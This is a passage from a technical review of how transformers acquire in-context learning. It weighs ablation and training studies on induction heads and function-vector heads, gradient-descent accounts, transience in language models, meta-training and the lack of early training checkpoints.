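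When heads were chosen for ablation by score alone, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, but the difference shrank as more heads were removed.

This second result arises because function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, at around the 90th to 95th percentile. The top 2% of heads by each score hardly overlap, and in seven of the 12 models they have no head in common. But ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads.

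Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this with "ablation with exclusion". When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads (about 20 heads in a model with 1,024), and vice versa. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads then disappeared. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still hurt it badly, even with the top induction heads left in place. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

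The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed in larger models. These ablations are therefore compatible with those of Olsson and colleagues.

### How much the exclusion explains

Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for function-vector scores, so some of the effect they found may come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. I doubt this explains the whole effect, since they ablated only 1% to 3% of the heads, and at that level the two groups barely overlapped in Yin and Steinhardt's models. The choice of tasks probably matters as much. To spot an alternating pattern, a model has to detect that a letter has appeared before, which is close to what an induction head does. The model can also copy the labels "Foo" and "Bar" from the prompt.

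Exclusion leaves intact every head that scores high on both measures, so it can't show whether such a head helps by matching tokens or by carrying a code for the task. Blocking only the matching attention, as Crosbie and Shutova did, would help separate these two explanations.

Ablating heads by score can also miss backup heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five heads that behaved like induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's gain from copying. Other heads in the same group, which had almost no effect individually, accounted for part of the rest. This is less of a problem for Yin and Steinhardt's larger ablations, which removed up to 20% of all heads.

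The effect of function-vector heads may also be harder to interpret than it looks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* divides them into "writers" and "cancellers" in three Pythia models. If the two kinds work against each other, removing both shows only their net effect.

### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Even if a finished model hardly uses its induction heads for few-shot tasks, it may have needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended with high function-vector scores first had high induction scores, which then declined, and they never saw a head change in the other direction.

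They offer two possible explanations. One is that the network first learns simple matching with induction heads, then repurposes some of those heads for a more effective mechanism. The other is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The stepping-stone account doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Function-vector heads with little induction behaviour also mattered a lot, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the combination is what counts.

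Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. This order could arise because induction heads get few-shot learning started, or because they are simply easier to learn and have no influence on what comes later. Researchers have to intervene in training to tell these explanations apart.

### Training without a reward for copying

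In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with a method they call HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the pairs A B and E F both occur twice, so the loss leaves out the second B and the second F. It still includes the second A and the second E, because an induction head couldn't have predicted them.

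Researchers trained two models with a billion weights each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain this. At step 5,000, a model trained with equally many random tokens excluded from the loss had an accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

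The HAPAX model also had weaker induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them in a burst. In the HAPAX model only one did, and the scores rose gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require generating an answer, such as completing "Egypt" with "Cairo" after seeing "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". With five examples, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When the researchers chose examples that didn't contain the right answer, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

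| Tasks (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
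| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

One task in the last group is to judge the sentiment of a text. The ordinary model scored 64.6% on it with normal examples and 2.7% when the right answer was kept out of the examples. If a task has only two labels, keeping the right one out leaves all five examples showing the wrong one. A model that has learned from the examples which labels to use will then nearly always be wrong. So the 2.7% doesn't show that the ordinary model failed to learn from its context, and the test favours HAPAX on tasks like this.

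Without these three tasks, HAPAX averages 20.4% and the ordinary model 18.8% with normal examples. With the answer kept out, HAPAX averages 22.5% and the ordinary model 16.1%. The main result therefore doesn't depend on these tasks. But the drop from 39.2% to 9.4% means that weakening induction heads hurt one very common kind of few-shot task, sorting texts into classes whose names appear in the prompt.

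The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, and they mattered more for its few-shot accuracy than the heads with high prefix-matching scores. When the answer was kept out, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the stepping-stone account, in which function-vector heads can form only after a burst of induction heads.

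### What the token-loss difference records

The token-loss difference gave very different results for the same models. Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more seeds. In those runs, the ordinary models' score rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42, close to the 0.4 that Olsson and colleagues had found. The HAPAX models' score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then went negative, so by this measure they kept getting worse at in-context learning even while their few-shot accuracy was improving.

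The researchers then recalculated the score for their main models, using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's score no longer jumped suddenly or differed significantly from the HAPAX model's. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues took to be the emergence of in-context learning seems to come mostly from copying.

Copying still counts as in-context learning under the broad definition, but the score is a poor indicator of when a model becomes able to learn a task from examples.

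### Training with extra copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead trained models on extra copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens to the training data. At the start of training, a snippet comes before half of the natural texts, and this share falls steadily to zero. As a control, some models got snippets with the second half reversed. All models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

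In the models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion weights, the copy snippets led to induction behaviour in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. Few-shot results hardly changed. At 0.5 billion weights, the average over 14 standard benchmarks was 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without them. Among the models with a billion weights, the one trained only on natural text did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as changing capital letters or choosing an item from a list.

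That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because at this size the snippets hadn't produced more induction heads. Sabry and Belz counted 12 active ones in the model trained on natural text and six in the model trained with copy snippets. The snippets also replaced natural text, and the models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size. This loss could have cancelled out a small benefit from extra induction heads.

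In any case, Bi-Induct mainly tests whether more induction heads are enough to improve few-shot learning. They could be necessary without being enough.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that reducing a model's copying may not be enough to make it learn from a prompt. The prompts define endings for made-up words, show three of the four possible combinations, and ask for the fourth. In one example, copying the most similar case gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". The researchers continued training a model with 360 million weights and penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer. Those heads almost stopped attending to the wrong ending, but the model still never wrote the right word. It did learn to do so when trained on documents that gave it practice in using such definitions.

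The order of events in ordinary training also suggests that copying isn't enough. Induction heads usually form within the first few billion tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on this task rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the missing form without a list of choices at about 3.6 trillion.

### The case that remains for induction heads

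HAPAX weakens induction heads but doesn't eliminate them. By the end of training, the HAPAX model could still continue about a third as many random sequences as the ordinary model, and one of its heads had a very high prefix-matching score. HAPAX therefore doesn't rule out that a few induction heads are enough for function-vector heads to start forming.

Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version, which leaves out tokens that complete either an identical pair or a similar one. Random copying fell by 89%, and this time few-shot accuracy fell too. With normal examples, accuracy was 10.9%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. With the answer kept out of the examples, it was 12.8%, compared with 15.1%.

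This is the result we would expect if few-shot learning needs induction heads, since they are nearly gone. But the stricter version also removes 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, so the model may have had too little to learn from. The control with random tokens can't rule this out, because it matched only the milder version and stopped after 5,000 steps. Translation also improved, from 4.3% in the ordinary model to 7.9%, which would be strange if the model had lost a general ability to learn from examples.

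Another weakness is that the main comparison uses only one training seed. The margins of error that Şahin and colleagues report account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so I wouldn't read anything into the difference between 19.5% and 20.6%. Two extra seeds showed the same general pattern, although they used different hardware and numerical precision. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights also showed it, with HAPAX averaging 25.2% and ordinary training 23.0%. The main result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Low accuracy is perhaps a bigger concern, since both of the smaller models scored under 10% on many of the tasks.

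Accuracy did fall on tasks that require copying. It dropped from 94.9% to 19.1% on picking the first of three words, and from 72.0% to 19.9% on finding a person's name in a sentence. People often use few-shot prompts for tasks like these, so it would be wrong to say that few-shot learning in general doesn't need induction heads.

Sabry and Belz's ablations also seem to support the view that few-shot learning needs induction heads. In their largest model trained on natural text, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered scores on the simple tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads lowered them by 4.0%. But they didn't exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so some of the drop may come from removing those heads, which is the problem Yin and Steinhardt identified.

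How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of model at the scale of about 3 billion weights. One had all 36 layers from the start. A depth-grown model went from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. A looped model ran the same block of layers twice, so it had fewer separate weights.

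Duplication spread induction heads through the grown model. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads in the original four layers. When Kapl and colleagues ablated a large enough share of induction heads, again sparing the top function-vector heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

With 9% of heads ablated, the increase in loss from removing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens, while the increase from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off. Late in the context, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. A test that stops at token 500 would miss much of the effect of removing induction heads.

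This is a good argument that induction heads matter for using long contexts, but a weaker one that they matter for few-shot learning. In all three models, removing function-vector heads still hurt performance on few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

### An experiment that could settle it

Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. The simple ways of doing this don't work. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset strong induction heads in a model with 160 million weights, it formed about three times as many as usual. Similarly, in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), changes to the training data of a Pythia model of that size weakened some induction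 heads while others became stronger. An experiment therefore has to track throughout training how well the model copies, not just how its heads attend.

A convincing version would need several seeds for each of these kinds of training:

- ordinary training;
- training like HAPAX, with copying suppressed to different degrees, down to almost nothing;
- for each degree, a control that leaves equally many random tokens out of the loss until the end of training;
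- ordinary training with a separate component that does the copying.

The last kind looks feasible. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with 1.7 billion weights and a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models but had only four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones.

The few-shot tasks should have many possible answers, so that leaving the correct answer out of the examples doesn't mislead the model. They should also use rules that the model can't infer from the query alone.

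If function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy developed as well as in the controls, even with almost no copying, few-shot learning of this kind wouldn't need induction heads. If accuracy fell further below the controls the more copying was suppressed, the defenders would have a strong case. The models with a copying component could then help test whether few-shot learning depends on the heads themselves or only on the ability to copy. If those models did well on the same tasks with very few induction heads, the ability to copy would be what matters.

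Another set of training runs could test the stepping-stone account directly by letting induction heads form and then suppressing them before function-vector heads appear. In the Pythia models, the suppression would start somewhere between steps 1,000 and 16,000.

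## Whether findings from small networks hold for large language models

Most controlled experiments on the emergence of in-context learning use networks thousands of times smaller than the language models they are meant to explain. Their findings about when induction heads form hold up fairly well in large models, but the idea that transformers learn from a prompt by gradient descent has little support outside small networks. Researchers have seen language models lose in-context learning, but only in a narrow form.

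### What small studies leave out

| | Typical small study | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One or two layers, often without perceptrons | Dozens of layers, with perceptrons |
| Training data | One task per sequence, in a fixed format | Mixed text with no marked tasks |
| Repetition | The same tasks many times, or new tasks from one family | Most texts once, though common words and facts recur |
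| Training goal | Often only the answers to queries | Every next token |
| Later training | Usually none | Fine-tuning on instructions and other goals |

Repetition probably matters most for transience. If Turnbull and Simon are right that a network loses in-context learning as it finishes memorising its training tasks, a model that reads most texts once may never finish memorising them and so may keep in-context learning, at least for tasks that rarely recur.

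The format of the training data can also change the order in which abilities develop. Yang and colleagues measured whether a model's answer depended more on the most similar example in the prompt or on what the question asked for. In OLMo-2-7B, the question began to matter more between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, long before accuracy rose above chance. But when they trained a Pythia model directly on the task, both changes happened together, or accuracy rose first. A network trained only on one task may develop differently from one that learns it from general text.

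Fine-tuning adds a training stage that studies of small networks usually omit. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes models' weaker use of context after fine-tuning to the training data. In three common instruction datasets, few requests depended on text the user supplied, so a model could learn to pay less attention to it. Marking the requests that depended on supplied text improved results on tasks that require context.

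### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose that a transformer can train a small implicit model during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output with its weights fixed. The examples in the prompt serve as training data, and each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent, the same kind of error-reducing adjustment that ordinary training makes to the weights.

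Their construction uses linear attention and puts each input and its answer into one token. Take the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) again, with 4 as the query. Gradient descent on the model y = wx works like this:

1. Start with w = 0, so the errors on the two examples are 3 and 6.
2. Multiply each error by its input and take the average, which gives (3·1 + 6·2)/2 = 7.5.
3. Change w by this amount times the learning rate η, so w = 7.5η.
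4. Predict 4w = 30η for the query.

An attention head can get the same result without computing w. Suppose the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the answers 3 and 6, and the query is 4. The matching scores are 4·1 = 4 and 4·2 = 8. Without softmax, the head multiplies each value by its score and adds the products, which gives 4·3 + 8·6 = 60. Multiplying by η/2 gives 30η again. With η = 0.4, both methods predict 12, the right answer. One step is enough here only because there is a single coefficient.

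This construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test that, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten coefficients. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent. Its weights also almost exactly matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale, and a network with weights halfway between the two had the same loss. The layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Together, these results are very strong evidence that this network learned to perform a step of gradient descent.

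The match between trained networks and gradient descent becomes weaker as the network gets more realistic. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, but for five layers this meant tuning ten additional numbers. The match was worse with softmax attention. One reason to expect the close match for one layer is that a single gradient step on a linear model makes a prediction that is linear in the query, which is the kind of function that a linear attention layer computes.

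When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer network inputs and answers as separate tokens, it first merged neighbouring tokens and then matched one step of gradient descent. The first layer works much like the previous-token head in an induction circuit, so the gradient-descent and induction-head accounts may describe parts of the same process. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, but they hypothesised that language models use similar mechanisms.

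### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these results show what a transformer can do when trained for regression, not what a model does after ordinary pretraining. In a translation prompt, for example, fitting the pairs "maison → house" and "chat → cat" could not turn "chien" into "dog" unless the model already knew the word.

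Some of Shen and colleagues' more technical objections are less convincing. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero for a model with LLaMA's dimensions, whereas LLaMA's actual matrices contain far fewer values near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so many less sparse matrices would be equivalent. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-J's weights kept changing during a stretch of training in which its few-shot accuracy on news classification hardly changed. This rules out a single fixed set of weights, but the weights could still have moved between equivalent sets.

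The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten orders, its predictions varied considerably, and more than when they fine-tuned the model on one example at a time, where order does matter.

They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples and checked how many of its ten most likely next tokens matched those of the prompted model. The overlap was smaller than between two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 42% on news classification, compared with 69% for 512 examples.

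This is good evidence that prompting isn't equivalent to fine-tuning LLaMA's own weights. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' claim, which concerns a learned model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues leave that question open. They tried to address it by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they couldn't test every candidate, and the implicit model may not correspond to any of the real weights.

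A more recent account avoids the restriction to linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding examples to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as leaving them out and changing the weights of its perceptron. Suppose the attention part passes on the number 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the perceptron's first step multiplies this number by 5. The result with the examples is 15. Without them, the perceptron would get the same result if its weight were 7.5. In a real block, the change to the weight matrix W is

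ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²,

where a and a′ are the attention outputs without and with the examples.

The formula is exact, but it applies to any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that can't learn anything in context. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. So the gradient form alone isn't evidence that a model learns a task. The loss also has to measure errors on the task, which they show analytically only for linear attention with particular weights. Their experiments with softmax attention also use linear functions, so this has yet to be shown for language models.

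### Whether language models lose the ability

The best evidence for transience in language models concerns words that a model has never seen. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ordinary in-context learning from a stricter kind, called structural. A model has the structural kind if it can still do a task after the researchers replace a word's vector with random numbers, so that the only information it has about the word is where it occurs.

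They first studied MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words, with checkpoints from several training runs. In sentences such as "The dog is happy", they replaced both the noun and the adjective with random vectors. They then tested whether a simple classifier could still tell the noun from the adjective using the model's internal vectors. The classifier's accuracy rose early in the model's training and later fell to chance. With real words in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog", the models increasingly relied on the word's identity instead of its position.

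The second test used Pythia-1.4B, which, like most current language models, predicts the next token. The prompts had the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and the score compared the probabilities of Z and Y. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% with ordinary letters, but with a random vector for X it rose early and then fell below chance.

That last detail suggests that the model was still using its context. Y followed "X are" earlier in the prompt, so a model that simply copies will choose it. A score below chance is therefore compatible with a model that copies strongly but fails to combine the two premises.

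The loss was also easy to reverse in GPT-2 large, which scored 2% with random vectors. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text while replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors, and restored the original word vectors after each step. Its score rose to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text didn't help. The model could evidently still reason about the pattern but had come to depend on word vectors like those it had trained on.

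A small, four-layer transformer also lost structural in-context learning while keeping the ordinary kind, on a version of the labelling task from 2022. Regularisation, which had preserved in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' experiments, didn't preserve the structural kind in a similar small model. Resetting the word vectors every 1,000 steps preserved it, and resetting them only early in training let the network keep it and also memorise common words.

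The findings from small networks partly hold for language models, but the effect there is narrower than a general loss of few-shot learning. For models that predict the next token, the checkpoint evidence comes from one kind of syllogism in one model. The effect probably matters most in practice for very rare tokens, whose vectors have changed little since the start of training.

A drop in the middle of training can also be temporary. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows Pythia-160M on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Anna" rather than "Tom". The model's accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Someone who stopped measuring when accuracy was lowest might have thought the drop was permanent.

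Broader few-shot tests are evidence against a lasting decline in in-context learning. Wang and colleagues tested checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo, Amber and other models on 16 classification datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Accuracy with correct labels fluctuated considerably but was highest at the end of training. Task recognition and task learning usually didn't peak at the same time, so one can decline while overall accuracy improves.

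Their evidence that the two abilities compete is harder to assess. They count the abilities as competing whenever one score rises and the other falls by more than one point between checkpoints. This happened more than half the time for some models. But two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the count alone doesn't show that one ability suppresses the other.

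### Meta-training on a larger scale

Meta-training also works outside toy problems. In 2021, Min, Lewis, Zettlemoyer and Hajishirzi introduced MetaICL, which trains a language model on prompts containing examples from many different language tasks. They used 142 datasets and kept the training and test tasks separate. Their model, based on GPT-2 large, did better on new tasks than models without this training, and sometimes outperformed models with nearly eight times as many weights. More diverse training tasks gave better results, as in the regression experiments. However, later tests found that putting random labels on the examples in the prompt hardly hurt MetaICL's performance, so some of the gain may have come from recognising tasks rather than learning them.

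TabPFN is a clearer case of learning from examples. Its developers train a transformer on millions of synthetic tables, each generated by a different random process. To apply it to a real table, a user puts the rows with known answers into its context, and it predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. On classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest alternatives did after four hours of tuning. In November 2025, the developers released TabPFN-2.5 for tables with up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. They reported that on a standard benchmark it matched another combination of models tuned for four hours.

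These results show that meta-training can produce a useful general learning procedure if researchers can generate enough varied tasks. But TabPFN trains almost entirely on such tasks, so the results don't show that language models acquire in-context learning the same way.

A direct comparison suggests that small transformers and large language models can reach similar results in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues gave both kinds of model regression problems, along with a description of the likely coefficients. For small transformers meta-trained on such problems, one type of reliable description helped as much as 14.3 examples, close to the ideal 16.1. But these networks' weights encoded how reliable the descriptions had been in training. Networks trained with one wrong description in ten still relied too little on descriptions when all of them were right, and got only 60% of the possible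 benefit.

Pretrained language models could read the reliability in the prompt. All of them underused very specific descriptions when they answered without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal predictor with it. A model that writes out intermediate steps can do calculations that don't fit into one forward pass, so a circuit found in a small network can't by itself explain how such a model learns from its prompt.

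### Size and length of training

One argument for studying small models is that some regularities recur across sizes. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to the onset of induction heads doesn't need model size, and the onset varied little when they repeated six of their small-model set-ups with two more seeds. In Yang and colleagues' data, every model that learned to combine definitions came to depend more on the question than on the closest example before or around the time its accuracy passed chance. Two of these models, OLMo-3 and Comma, come from different developers.

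Critics can answer that a mechanism's importance may change with model size even if it forms at the expected point in training. Function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy in larger models, and larger models often follow flipped labels more than smaller ones do. Wang and colleagues found that the conflict they measured between task recognition and task learning weakened with size, with one exception among six Pythia models.

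But model size is often confounded with training length and training data. Yang and colleagues found that Pythia-12B still tended to copy the closest example, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, applied the definitions. The Pythia models trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B needed before the question became the stronger influence on its answers. Pythia-12B's training may therefore have ended too early. Longer training isn't always enough, since several other models with long training runs also failed to learn the task. Still, Pythia-12B is a risky guide to current models of the same size.

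### Too few early checkpoints

Pythia is prominent in this research because it is one of the few public series with checkpoints from the start of training. Aoyama and colleagues judged it the only one suitable for studying the onset of induction heads. The OLMo models they considered have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the first comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the onset has probably passed. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that SmolLM2's checkpoints also start late and that intermediate checkpoints are generally rare.

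Even Pythia has gaps between its checkpoints, which come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The formula places the onset at about step 390, between the checkpoints at 256 and 512. Studies that use evenly spaced checkpoints miss the onset altogether. Sixteen checkpoints spread evenly over the whole Pythia run, as in Wang and colleagues' study, would be about 9,000 steps apart.

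The most useful release would be a current model with checkpoints every 0.2 billion tokens up to 5 billion, then at regular intervals until the end of pretraining. For a model with 7 billion weights stored in 16 bits, each checkpoint takes about 14 gigabytes, so the 25 early ones would need about 350 gigabytes. Two or three smaller models trained on the same data with different seeds would help distinguish real changes from chance. To study transience, researchers would also need checkpoints from every stage of fine-tuning and the order of the training data, which shows how often each item had appeared by each checkpoint.
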